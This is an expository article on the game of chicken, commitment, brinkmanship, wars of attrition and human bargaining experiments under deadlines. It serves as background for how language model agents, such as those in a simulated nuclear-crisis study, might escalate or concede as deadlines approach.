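# How Language Model Agents Behave as Deadlines Approach in Games of Chicken

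## The game of chicken, deadlines and language model agents

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other on a road wide enough for one car. A driver who swerves loses face, and a driver who stays on course wins if the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They use the name "chicken" for any contest in which each side does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Writers on strategy have seen the same pattern in strikes, price wars and nuclear standoffs.

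In recent years researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play games of chicken. They give the model a role, a history and a set of actions, and the model chooses an action each turn, which makes it a language model agent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of simulated nuclear crises, Payne (2026) writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how such systems might assist human judgment in a crisis. Crises tend to have deadlines, so how an agent behaves when time runs short matters in practice.

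### The payoffs

Each cell in the table below lists driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A holds** | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If A is sure B will hold, A should swerve, since losing 10 is better than losing 100. If A is sure B will swerve, A should hold and gain 10. So each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This game has two in which both players make a definite choice: A holds and B swerves, or B holds and A swerves. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table give no reason to expect one over the other.

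There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers leave the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that B holds. Then A can expect:

- from holding: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- from swerving: 0(1 − p) − 10p = −10p

Holding and swerving have equal expected payoffs when p = 0.1. If each driver holds with probability 0.1, neither can do better by changing. Both swerve 81% of the time, one of them wins 18% of the time, and they collide 1% of the time. On average each loses 1, which is worse than the 0 they would get by agreeing to swerve. But that agreement would not last, because a driver who expected the other to swerve could gain 10 by holding.

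The same 0.1 is the threshold for a single driver, who should hold if they think the chance that the other will hold is below 10%, and otherwise swerve. Changing the crash payoff from −100 to −1,000 lowers both this threshold and p to 0.01. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a high-stakes game of chicken, with a worse payoff for a collision, to test whether the stakes affect language models' risk-taking.

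### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Chicken is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field, in which two suspects each choose to stay silent or inform on the other. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, separates the two by the order of four payoffs. T is the payoff for holding out against a player who gives way, R for both giving way, S for giving way alone, and P for both holding out. The order is T > R > S > P in chicken and T > R > P > S in the prisoner's dilemma. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) gives general tables for both games, which differ only in this swap of the two lowest payoffs.

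Swapping the two worst payoffs in chicken turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, where holding is better whatever the other driver does. Suppose each driver lost 10 in a crash and a driver who swerved alone lost 100. Holding would then be better if the other driver held (−10 against −100) and also if the other driver swerved (+10 against 0), so a player would not need to predict the opponent's move. We therefore learn very little about an agent's nerve when it refuses to yield in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in chicken refusing is a bet that the other side will yield.

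An experiment's label also doesn't settle which game the agents are playing. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) includes a game called chicken in which both players get 0 if both swerve and also 0 if both stay, while a lone swerver gets 1 and a lone stayer gets 10. A collision is therefore only 1 point worse for a player than swerving alone, and no worse than both swerving. By the same calculation as above, each player stays with probability 10/11, so they collide about 83% of the time. The paper's Hawk-Dove game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the right order, is the one that has the structure of chicken.

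Payne's simulation is harder to classify because it seems to have elements of both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Payne likens its simultaneous moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each side must act without seeing what the other is doing. Territory goes to whichever side escalates further, which rewards escalation much as a prisoner's dilemma rewards defection. But if both sides choose all-out nuclear war, the game ends in mutual destruction, which is the equivalent of a crash in chicken.

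### Bargaining as chicken

A negotiation can be a game of chicken even without a threat of violence. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and treats haggling over the price of a house as the same sort of problem. Both sides prefer any deal within some range to no deal, but within that range, more for one means less for the other. Somebody has to make the last concession, and Schelling writes that he does so "because he thinks the other will not."

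In one example of chicken, two negotiators have 100 tokens to divide. If both give way, they get 50 each. If one insists on 70 and the other gives way, they get 70 and 30. If both insist, they get nothing. Each negotiator's possible payoffs, from best to worst, are 70 for insisting alone, 50 if both give way, 30 for giving way alone and 0 if both insist, which is the ordering that makes the game chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, each insists with probability 0.4, so the talks fail 16% of the time. The same set of tests that includes the high-stakes chicken game also includes a closely related game, the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share of 100 tokens at once and get zero if their demands add up to more than 100.

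A negotiation is a game of chicken only if failing to agree is the worst result for both sides. If each negotiator got 35 without a deal, insisting would beat giving way whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So we can't tell whether an agent that refuses to concede is being reckless without knowing what it gets if there is no deal.

### Commitment, brinkmanship and resolve

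The table does not determine who should yield, so a player may try to change the game through commitment, which means deliberately removing one's own ability to back down. If one driver can no longer swerve, the other must choose between −10 and −100. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up so much that stopping is impossible. If the other driver realizes this, they have to yield.

Commitment works in bargaining too. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the buyer will refuse it. If the seller knows about the bet, as the tactic requires, the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also imagines bargainers who commit themselves by letter, where each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If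 both do, neither can yield and there is no sale.

Commitment of this kind is hard to arrange when the crash is a nuclear war, because a government's threat to destroy itself along with its enemy over a limited dispute is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed a way around this, the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts a process that might end in disaster, and "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control." In his example, two people are in a rowing boat, and one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both". The other won't believe this, but will have a reason to row if the first starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over.

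Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, where nobody can be sure how likely the next step is to cause a fall. If the brink were a sharp edge and a player had perfect footing, standing there would give the player no leverage, because the opponent could count on the player never to jump.

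Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis, argue that a strategist must keep a threat small because it may fail to move the opponent, or the threatened act may happen by accident. If threats always worked, their size would not matter, since nobody would ever carry one out.

A side's resolve is how much risk it will bear before it yields. The payoff table gives a rough measure of it. Suppose B is holding for now, so that A loses 10 for certain by yielding. If A stays in, the two sides crash with probability q, and otherwise B yields and A wins 10. A's expected payoff from staying in is 10 − 110q, which is better than −10 as long as q is below about 18%. If A lost 50 by yielding instead of 10, it would accept a risk of up to about 55%. Resolve in this sense depends on what a side would lose by yielding as well as on its temperament.

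Each side knows roughly what its own limit is but has to guess the other's, so the impression a player makes can matter more than the facts. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling quotes a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who has the means to make himself deadly. The man explains that he is protected by other people's belief that he would use those means, not by the means alone.

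### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its only information about the game comes from its training and the prompt, the text it receives before it responds, so the researchers have to describe the whole situation in the prompt.

Describing a simple game to a model takes a page or less. The template in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of other two-player games, has four parts. An opening instruction tells the model that it is a rational agent trying to maximize its own total payoff over many rounds. The prompt then gives the payoffs from the model's point of view, lists the past rounds, and requests a decision. The researchers change only the last line of that request when they vary how the model is to reason. Wording can matter in such prompts because models are trained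 on a lot of text about famous games. A neutral heading such as "Two-Player Decision Task" at least removes the most obvious cue. The instruction to maximize its own payoff also pushes the model toward a particular way of playing, so the results may not carry over to an agent with different instructions.

Payne built a far more elaborate setup for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model plays the leader of a nuclear power and is given a biography, a military balance and a scenario that sets out the stakes. One leader is cautious and deliberative, while the other is dramatic and has a high tolerance for risk, so some of the aggression in the games comes from the assigned roles. Payne had each model play both leaders, which helps to separate the effect of the role from that of the model.

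Each turn, the model first assesses the situation and both sides' abilities and credibility, then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a signal, which announces what it will do, and an action, which may differ from the signal. The opponent learns both only after making its own choice for that turn, so a signal can't influence that choice the way a driver visibly speeding up could. It can influence only later choices, through reputation. For this purpose, the prompt shows each model the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, along with a slowly fading record of any drastic escalation beyond what the opponent had announced.

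The actions come from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 options that runs from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional force to strategic nuclear war. The models see the options described in words, without the numbers that Payne uses to score them. Once a model reaches the nuclear rungs, an accident has a 5% to 15% chance of pushing its action one to three rungs higher than it chose. The opponent sees the resulting action but isn't told that it was an accident. This is quite close to Schelling's slope, because a model that chooses to step onto the nuclear rungs can't control exactly where it stops.

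The written reasoning is useful because it shows what the model took into account, or at least what it wrote down. Payne has the model write its assessment and forecast before it decides, so it can't compose them afterwards to fit the decision. The model could still base its choice on something other than what it wrote.

### Deadlines in turns and deadlines on a clock

A deadline is a known point after which players can no longer move. In the driving version of chicken, it is the moment after which swerving can no longer prevent a crash. Because both drivers choose only once, the payoff table does not include time, and an experiment has to add it.

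The simplest way to set a deadline is to limit the number of turns. In Payne's deadline games the limit is 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whoever holds more territory at that point wins. The other games, called "open-ended", have no deadline in the story but stop at turn 40, and the models know this. A turn has no fixed length in time. In one scenario the enemy may launch "within hours" and the limit is 15 turns, but the game doesn't advance until the model moves, whether it writes ten words or ten thousand first.

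When the deadline is set in minutes, every sentence of reasoning or negotiation uses up time, and the agent has to keep track of how much is left. A language model cannot tell the time unless the program running the game writes it into the prompt or gives the model a way to look it up. An agent could therefore miss a clock deadline for reasons unrelated to its resolve. This is much less likely when the deadline is a turn limit and the prompt includes the current turn, such as "turn 11 of 12". Evidence from one kind of deadline may not apply to the other.

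With either kind, it helps to distinguish escalation from concession. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes its chicken game as a measure of a model's willingness to "escalate or concede" as the risk of mutual loss grows, and those are the only options when there are two buttons to press. On an escalation ladder, a side can also use less force without conceding, for example by going from a full assault back to border shelling. To concede, it has to give the other side something, such as a withdrawal.

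Holding and swerving both depend on a guess about the opponent, and a bad guess can lead to a large loss. In the payoff table, a driver who thinks the other has a 5% chance of holding will hold, expecting to gain 4.5 on average. If the true chance is 50%, holding loses 45 on average, while swerving would have lost 5. So as a deadline approaches, the questions about language model agents are whether they escalate, whether they concede, and whether they predict the opponent's choice correctly.

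## What game theory predicts as a deadline nears

A player that is behind late in a game of chicken can escalate, concede or wait. Waiting has value while the opponent may still give way or the position may still improve. The payoff a player can expect from waiting and playing on is called its continuation value. A deadline removes this value, because a player that waits when no turns are left gets only what the current position is worth.

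### What a last escalation has to achieve

Suppose a side that is behind is considering one last escalation, with the same payoffs as before (10 for winning, −10 for yielding alone, −100 for a crash). Let q be the chance that the opponent yields to it. Escalating is then worth:

10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100

This has to be more than the side would get by holding back. How large q must be depends on the situation:

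| Situation | Value of holding back | Escalating pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Time remains, with an even chance of ending 10 up or 10 down | 0 | 100/110 = 0.91 |
| Deadline, with a certain loss of 10 | −10 | 90/110 = 0.82 |
| Deadline, with a certain loss valued at −80 | −80 | 20/110 = 0.18 |

The deadline alone lowers the threshold by 9 percentage points, so the side should still escalate only if it is fairly sure that the opponent will yield. In the third row, the scenario describes the same loss as national destruction, and the player values it at −80. The threshold drops another 64 points, so the wording of the stakes can matter far more than the deadline. If the loss were as bad as the crash, any chance of success would justify escalating.

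The two effects also reinforce each other. With time left, an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 80 is worth −35, which gives a threshold of 0.59. At the deadline the threshold falls to 0.18, a drop of 41 points instead of 9. A deadline therefore has its largest effect on a player who stood to gain a lot from the remaining time.

Conceding counts as another way of holding back. If the side could settle for a loss of 5, the threshold at the deadline would be 0.86 instead of 0.82. A side that is ahead has no reason to escalate, since it gains 10 by waiting and could gain no more by escalating.

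This calculation predicts that the losing side will escalate late unless it can get tolerable terms. It also allows for frequent breakdown when the stakes are high, because a player at the 0.18 threshold accepts an 82% chance of a crash. Escalation at the deadline by a side that was about to win would be evidence against the calculation, as would escalation by a player who had just forecast a q below its own threshold. Showing the latter requires knowing roughly how the player values each outcome.

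### Reasoning back from the last round

A deadline can affect play long before it arrives if players reason backwards from it. In backward induction, a player works out what everyone will do in the last round, uses that to work out what they will do in the round before, and so on back to the first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, holding out is better whatever the other player does, so both players hold out in the last round. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they have no reason to cooperate there either. The same argument applies to every earlier round, and they therefore never cooperate. The number of rounds makes no difference as long as both players know it. If players cooperated early and stopped near the end, or played the early rounds differently in 12-round and 40-round games, that would count against the strict version of this argument.

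Repeated chicken doesn't unravel in this way, because its last round has three equilibria instead of one. A can win, B can win, or both can randomize and lose 1 on average. The equilibrium the players expect can depend on what happened earlier, so they can use the last rounds to reward or punish earlier play.

In a three-round game, the threat of later losses can lead both players to swerve in round 1. Suppose both plan to swerve in round 1, then let A win round 2 and B win round 3, so that each gets 0 in total. If A holds in round 1 instead, A gains 10, but B then holds in both remaining rounds. A swerves both times, loses 20 and ends up with −10. So A does better by keeping to the plan, and the same goes for B. The threat is believable because once both expect B to hold and A to swerve, neither gains by doing anything else.

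The players can't keep swerving together until the end. In the last round, a player who is sure the other will swerve gains 10 by holding. In the second-to-last round, a player who holds gains 10 and can lose at most 10 as punishment, so both players would need to expect at least 0 from the last round for swerving to be worthwhile. None of the three equilibria gives them both that much.

Backward induction places few limits on play in the early rounds of repeated chicken. Near the end, it rules out only both players consistently swerving. In the last round, one player may swerve while the other goes straight, or both may choose at random. This prediction is hard to refute because players who choose at random usually both swerve. Refuting it would take a long series of games in which both players swerve in the last round almost every time.

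### The war of attrition

Repeated chicken offers a new prize in each round, but many standoffs have only one prize, which goes to whoever holds out longer. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version without a deadline, in which two players fight over a prize worth v and each loses 1 per turn of fighting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player quits with probability 1/(1 + v) per turn, which leaves the other indifferent between quitting and fighting on. If the prize is worth 9, that probability is 10% per turn however long the fight has lasted, so without a deadline, concessions don't bunch together at any particular moment.

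The player who values the prize more quits sooner on average and wins less often, because each player must quit at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between quitting and continuing. A player fighting for a smaller prize needs the opponent to quit at a higher rate to stay indifferent. Wolitzky calls this prediction paradoxical and shows that it no longer holds if each player might be a type that never quits.

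In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) model a contest with a fixed end. Their prediction depends on whether a player does better by reaching the end or by conceding shortly before it.

Suppose first that the deadline brings an outcome acceptable to both players. The prize is worth 10, each player loses 1 for every hour of fighting, and after 10 hours an arbitrator stops the fight and gives each player something worth 4. A player who reaches the deadline therefore ends up with 4 − 10 = −6. Quitting before hour 6 loses less than that and quitting later loses more, so nobody quits from hour 6 onward. Before then, in the equilibrium where neither player gives up at the outset, each quits at a rate of 10% an hour. There is about a 30% chance that neither has quit by hour 6, in which case the fight goes to the arbitrator.

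So concessions can stop well before a deadline, and both sides can reach the deadline without either having made a mistake. But Hendricks and colleagues point out that this gradual pattern requires both players to have the same turning point (hour 6 in the example), which is likely only if their positions are symmetric. Concessions between hour 6 and hour 10 would count against the model.

In chicken, the worst outcome is that neither player yields before the deadline. Hendricks and colleagues give the similar case of an oil company that loses its lease if it hasn't drilled by a certain time. If players can quit at any instant, gradual concession is no longer an equilibrium. Both would want to quit just before the crash, but if one is sure to do so, the other should wait. The one who is sure to quit then does better by quitting at once than by fighting first. The only remaining equilibria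 are those in which one side yields immediately.

A late standoff is also possible when time is divided into turns. Suppose the game ends as soon as someone yields, and the players crash only if both are still holding after the last turn. In that turn, they face the ordinary payoff table. If neither has reason to expect the other to yield, each holds with probability 0.1 and loses 1 on average.

If both players hold one turn earlier, they reach the last turn, which is worth −1 to each, instead of crashing for −100. Holding is therefore better whether the other player holds (−1 against −10) or swerves (10 against 0). The same is true of every turn before that. In effect, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma until the last turn, when the game becomes chicken. Both hold until then, and each swerves on the last turn with probability 0.9. This stays true if waiting lowers their payoffs, as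 long as the total reduction is less than 9.

In a war of attrition that ends in a crash if neither player concedes, game theory predicts either a surrender at the start or a rush of concessions in the last turn, with a small risk of a crash. Concessions spread evenly over the turns would be evidence against both predictions.

The players may also deal with each other after the deadline. Hendricks and colleagues note that when two firms fight a series of contests, the payoff for reaching the end of one includes the value of later contests. An agent that expects to face the same opponent again could reasonably behave differently at a deadline from one that doesn't.

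### Pretending to be stubborn

The war of attrition often has many equilibria, so we can't use it to predict which side will give way. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, narrow the equilibria to one by adding a small chance that each side is obstinate, meaning it has a fixed demand and never accepts less. A player who isn't obstinate can gain by pretending to be.

Suppose two negotiators have 100 tokens to divide and each demands 70. Each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, meaning they never accept less than 70. A negotiator who isn't obstinate can accept the remaining 30 at any time. A deal loses 10% of its value per turn, so a negotiator who waits one turn loses about 3 of the 30 tokens on offer. If the other side gives in, the negotiator gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the other side has a 7.5% chance of giving in each turn,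 and in equilibrium each side concedes at that rate.

The longer a side goes without conceding, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. The probability rises from 5% at the start to about 22% after 20 turns and 100% after 40, by which point any side that was only pretending has conceded. Both sides must reach 100% at the same moment. If A reached 100% first, B would concede at once unless B was also obstinate. If A was only pretending, it would have foreseen this and waited for B to concede, rather than conceding just beforehand.

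When the two sides differ, the one whose reputation would grow too slowly has to concede with some probability at the start. Either impatience or a large demand puts a side in this position, so making a modest demand is an advantage. Talks fail completely only if both sides really are obstinate, which happens here in 1 in 400 cases.

Abreu and Gul's model has no deadline. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) adds one that may arrive at any time within a given period. Concessions then depend on both impatience and the risk of losing the deal by waiting. The *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* (Fanning, 2016) shows that the results also hold when everyone knows the deadline but not how long an agreement will take to carry out. Its example is the last day on which sports teams can transfer players, when two clubs may agree before midnight and still lose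 the deal because they don't finish the paperwork.

Suppose again that both sides demand 70 tokens, that neither concedes at the start, and that the only downside of delay is the risk of missing the deadline. Let m be the chance that a deal agreed now would come too late. Fanning's formula then gives the probability that a particular side is still holding out as (1 − m)^0.75. The exponent is the 30 tokens a side risks by waiting, divided by the 40 it would gain if the other side gave in.

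| Chance that a deal agreed now is too late | Chance that a given side has already conceded |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 82% |

Nobody concedes while there is plenty of time, because they lose nothing by waiting. They concede only once the deal is in danger, and by then it is often too late. In this example about 40% of negotiations fail, even though both sides are obstinate in only 1 pair in 400. If deals took effect immediately and the deadline was a fixed turn, players would still lose nothing by waiting until that turn, so by this reasoning they would again rush to concede on the last turn.

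The 40% figure assumes that 70 is the only fixed demand either side can make. When negotiators can choose from many fixed demands and obstinate people are very rare, Fanning finds that the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For two negotiators in the same position, that is an even split.

In *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) summarize the prediction that many deals occur at the start, few in the middle, and another cluster near the deadline, while some negotiations fail. According to *Jack Fanning*, a Brown University profile, Fanning's interest in the subject dates to the summer of 2011, when Congress argued for weeks over the US debt ceiling and reached a deal just in time to avoid default.

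A steady flow of agreements throughout the talks would count against Fanning's model. So would gradual compromise, because in these models a side either sticks to its demand or gives in completely. Wolitzky reports that studies of union contracts find more compromise settlements than war-of-attrition models predict, and that one side rarely concedes everything.

Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a case in which pretending to be stubborn should stop working. Suppose the only obstinate negotiators are ones who demand 70 tokens, leaving 30 for the other side, and each negotiator can get 35 by walking away. Anyone convinced that the other side is obstinate would leave rather than accept 30, so a reputation for stubbornness gains nothing. The theory then predicts an immediate deal on the terms that two ordinary negotiators would have reached. Researchers could test this by changing only what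 an agent gets without a deal. If the agent still held out until the deadline, it would need some reason other than building a reputation for stubbornness.

### Brinkmanship as an auction of risk

Delay in bargaining uses up time or money, but in a nuclear crisis it makes each side less safe. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models Schelling's idea of brinkmanship as an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. The longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is to get out of control, and each state decides how much risk it will accept before backing down. If one state will accept a 12% risk of disaster and the other 7%, the first prevails unless disaster strikes before the risk reaches 7%. Both states run the lower of the two risks.

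Powell gives a formula for resolve, taken as the largest risk a state would run if that made it certain to prevail:

R = (w + s)/(w + d)

Here w is the gain from prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. The ordinary payoff table gives R = 20/110, the same 18% limit as in the driving example. If submitting costs 80, R rises to 90/110, or 82%. The threshold for a last escalation is 1 − R, so a state that will accept an 18% risk of disaster needs an 82% chance that its opponent will yield.

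States normally bid far less than their resolve, because a higher bid increases the danger without guaranteeing success. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

In Powell's model, there is no crisis if both states know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute state gives way at the start, because it would still lose after running a risk. Crises happen when each state thinks it may be the more resolute, and they are most dangerous when the balance of resolve is least clear. A long confrontation between two players who both knew which of them would outlast the other would therefore count against the model.

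The game-theoretic model has no deadline, so it yields no prediction about how players behave as one nears. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that if a crisis becomes dangerous more quickly, states drop out sooner and run the same total risk. So shortening a crisis shouldn't increase the total risk if the stakes and beliefs stay the same. A deadline could still matter by making it worse to submit or by changing what each side believes about the other. If players took greater risks just because they had fewer turns, with everything else equal, the model would be missing something important.

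It also leaves out military strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell adds a trade-off in which using more force also raises the risk of escalation. A challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* likewise models states that fight a conventional war over an asset, knowing that the war may accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

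*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening to achieve a limited conventional success, if it has the forces to do so without escalating further than it wants to. This offers another explanation for late escalation in a simulation like Payne's, where whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins. A player can win there by seizing enough ground to be ahead, without making its opponent back down as brinkmanship requires.

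## How people behave near deadlines

People who bargain against a deadline often settle only in the last moments, a pattern that economists call the deadline effect. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which the parties settled 70% of cases in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. We can't tell from court records why the parties waited, because lawyers may need that long to prepare. In a laboratory, players can learn everything relevant before they start, so a delay needs some other explanation.

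The economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran a long series of such experiments. *Behavioural Economics* (Crawford 2013) describes the rules. Two strangers at separate computers had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could send messages and proposals at any time until an on-screen clock ran out. If they had no deal by then, both got nothing.

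When both players knew both prizes, they could disagree about what was fair. One fair split is 50 tickets each, and another is 80 tickets for the $5 player, which gives both players expected winnings of $4. Agreements averaged about halfway between the two. In three of the early experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs reached no deal, depending on the conditions. Failures were most common when players knew enough to argue for more than one fair split, or weren't sure what the other side knew.

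Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that deals bunched just before the deadline. According to Gneezy and colleagues, the details of the bargaining affected the terms of the deals much more than they affected this bunching. Bannikova, Dery and colleagues (2020) report in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* that even complete information did little to speed up agreement.

### The same game with and without a deadline

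To isolate the effect of a deadline, Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people play a bargaining game and gave only some groups a deadline. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer can raise the offer or walk out, which leaves both with nothing.

Backward induction favours the responder when there is no deadline, because the responder can keep refusing and a proposer who cares only about money will always raise the offer. A deadline lets the proposer wait until the last second and make an offer that the responder has no time to refuse safely. Each person played 25 games with changing partners. The failure rates below come from the numbers of deals that Gneezy and colleagues report.

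| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted offer, out of 25 tokens | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without a deal | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Games without a deal, last five games only | 2% | 12% | 22% |

The deadline changed the terms in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. A purely selfish proposer would have offered one token at the last second. Practice almost eliminated failures in the game without a deadline, but had no effect on them under the one-minute limit.

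When players had one minute to bargain, they made 87.5% of their deals in the last ten seconds. With three minutes, they made 75.6% in the last 20 seconds. Players without a deadline made 42% of their deals within the first 40 seconds, so people who could have agreed quickly were waiting on purpose when they had a deadline.

Under the one-minute limit, few proposers walked out, and many more games ended because time ran out. Some of those players may have been refusing to yield, and others may have been too slow.

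In another version, the proposer could leave the first responder and bargain with a second one. Only 1 of 225 games with a three-minute deadline ended without a deal, and the average accepted offer fell to 8.5 tokens. The failures seen in the two-player game largely disappeared once the proposer had an alternative and responders risked being left out, so a deadline doesn't automatically cause them.

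### Shorter deadlines

At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs under deadlines of different lengths. Each pair played two department heads dividing a salary budget. A quiz determined who was the high performer, and the students read in the instructions that the company used to give the high performer two-thirds of the budget. High performers tended to open by asking for about two-thirds, and low performers by asking for half. As in Roth's experiments, each side could justify waiting for the other to give way.

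With ten minutes to talk, 4 of 89 pairs of students failed to agree. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 failed, and with 45 seconds, 38% did. In the 90-second talks, each pair exchanged about five proposals. Their opening demands were no further apart than in the ten-minute talks, and those who reached a deal had conceded about as much. People seem to have bargained about as hard under the short deadline but run out of time more often. But each student bargained only once, so they may have underestimated how long reaching a deal would take.

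Half of the deals in the 90-second talks came in the last five seconds, compared with 31% in the ten-minute talks. These percentages leave out the pairs that never agreed. As a share of all pairs, last-moment deals made up 34% in the 90-second talks and 29% in the ten-minute talks. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of a stronger deadline effect in the shorter talks. Including pairs that never agreed also lowers Gneezy and colleagues' figure from 87.5% of deals to about 68% of all one-minute games.

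A deadline counted in turns may work differently. *Concession Bargaining* describes an experiment in which two people had a limited number of attempts to agree. Talks failed about as often whether or not the two sides could see each other's earlier offers. With more attempts, people conceded less, so talks failed more often. In the Bilkent experiment, by contrast, more time led to fewer failures. Extra minutes may give people time to work out a deal, while extra turns may only give them more chances to hold out. If so, we shouldn't judge a model playing under a turn limit by how people behave under a time limit.

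The rules of the game also affect how long people wait. *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* reports that people agreed earlier when the amount to be divided shrank over time, and when they took turns in the two roles.

### Who gives way under time pressure

Research in psychology and management has often found that time pressure helps people agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that high time pressure made negotiators more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement. The effect on their strategy was stronger when the deadline was near and when the negotiation was simple.

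The effects were weaker when the opponent was inflexible and used a tough strategy. Rewards for good performance also weakened the effect on cooperation. Both conditions are typical of chicken, where the opponent may be determined not to yield and a player gains by outlasting them. The average result may therefore overstate how readily people give way in the game.

The effect of time pressure also depends on negotiators' motives. Carnevale and Lawler (1986) found that it led to failed talks and poor outcomes when negotiators sought their own gain, as Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) note in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Many experiments instruct a language model to maximize its own payoff, so self-interested negotiators are a fairer comparison for such a model than the average participant in the meta-analysis.

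Time pressure can also lead to worse deals. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two studies in which negotiators under time pressure relied more on mental shortcuts and found fewer deals that benefited both sides.

### Chicken and the risk of a breakdown

Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, tested how time pressure affects people in a negotiation with the payoffs of chicken. When people negotiated only for themselves, time pressure made them less competitive and more likely to reach agreement. It had the opposite effect when they negotiated on behalf of constituents to whom they were accountable.

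One possible reason is that yielding is worse for a representative, because the constituents may see it as weakness. In Powell's formula, the worse it is for a player to submit, the greater the player's resolve. National leaders also answer to constituents, so this second result is the better benchmark for a simulation in which models play leaders. But a model's constituents are only described in a prompt, and we can't assume that a description puts the same pressure on a model as real constituents put on a person.

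A player in chicken also has to judge how far it is safe to push. Gneezy and colleagues' game without a deadline shows how well people do this, because a responder who refuses an offer risks the proposer walking out. No proposer walked out after a responder refused fewer than 12 tokens. Proposers walked out after about 2% of refusals of 12 tokens (4 of 166) and about 20% of refusals of 13 tokens (25 of 128).

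Suppose a responder refuses 13 tokens in the hope of getting 14. Refusing is better on average only if the chance of a walkout is below 1 in 14, or about 7%. At the actual rate of 20%, a responder who refuses can expect only about 11.3 tokens. Yet responders refused 13 in 128 of 208 cases. Some may have hoped for more than 14, but many seem to have pushed too far because they underestimated how willing the other side was to walk out.

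With a deadline, responders risked a walkout by refusing lower offers than in the game without one. When a responder refused 11 tokens, the proposer walked out about 3% of the time, compared with never in the game without a deadline. In the three-minute game, some proposers walked out after a responder refused as little as 5 tokens.

This is only partly like brinkmanship, because the proposer decides whether to walk out, while the person rocking Schelling's rowing boat can't be sure of stopping in time. Research on time pressure and risk gives no simple prediction for that kind of danger. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, reviewed four decades of studies and found that time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the measured effects and reduced it in 61.5%. They propose that the direction depends partly on how severe and how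 noticeable the possible bad outcome is. So we can't assume that taking more risks near a deadline is just a normal human reaction to time pressure.

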